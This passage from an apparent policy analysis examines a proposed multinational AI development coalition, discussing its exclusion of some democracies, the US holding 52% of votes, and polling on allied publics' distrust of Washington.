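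The plan also excludes many democracies from the founding group, whose members were selected for their intelligence ties with the US or their place in the chip industry. India, Brazil and South Africa would not be founders. About 640 million Indians voted in the 2024 election, which is close to the total population of the nine founding countries. A supporter can defend the selection as a practical way to get started, but then the case for the nine rests on what they can contribute rather than on how democratic they are.

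Outsiders would have no votes, only the benefits and assurances already described, which the coalition could later withdraw. Forethought would be reluctant to give authoritarian states much formal power anyway. Adding more democracies would strengthen the project's claim to speak for others, but it would also slow decisions and increase the number of people who could leak its secrets.

### Trust in the United States

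Allied governments would have to defend any of these arrangements to their own voters, many of whom do not trust Washington. In a Pew Research Center survey of 24 countries in spring 2025, a median of 34% of people had confidence in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs, and 62% did not. That summer Pew reported that 59% of Canadians named the United States as the greatest threat to their country, though it was also the country Canadians most often named as their most important ally.

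In January 2026 the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published a poll in which only 16% of people in the EU countries it surveyed considered the US an ally, while 20% considered it a rival or an enemy. The most common view was that the US was a necessary partner. None of these polls asked who should control advanced AI, but Segal warns that if Washington politicises its relations with AI companies, foreign partners may come to distrust American technology and adopt it more slowly.

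People's answers to such questions depend heavily on who is president. Across 12 countries that Pew surveyed in both years, median confidence in the US president rose from 17% under Trump in 2020 to 75% under Joe Biden in 2021. Allied voters with little trust in the US in 2026 may therefore accept American leadership under a later president, but an arrangement based on trusting the president could lose their support after a single American election. Allied governments would find it easier to defend an arrangement that gave them formal rights, but only if their voters believed Washington would respect those rights. A project in which the US held 52% of the votes might not persuade them.
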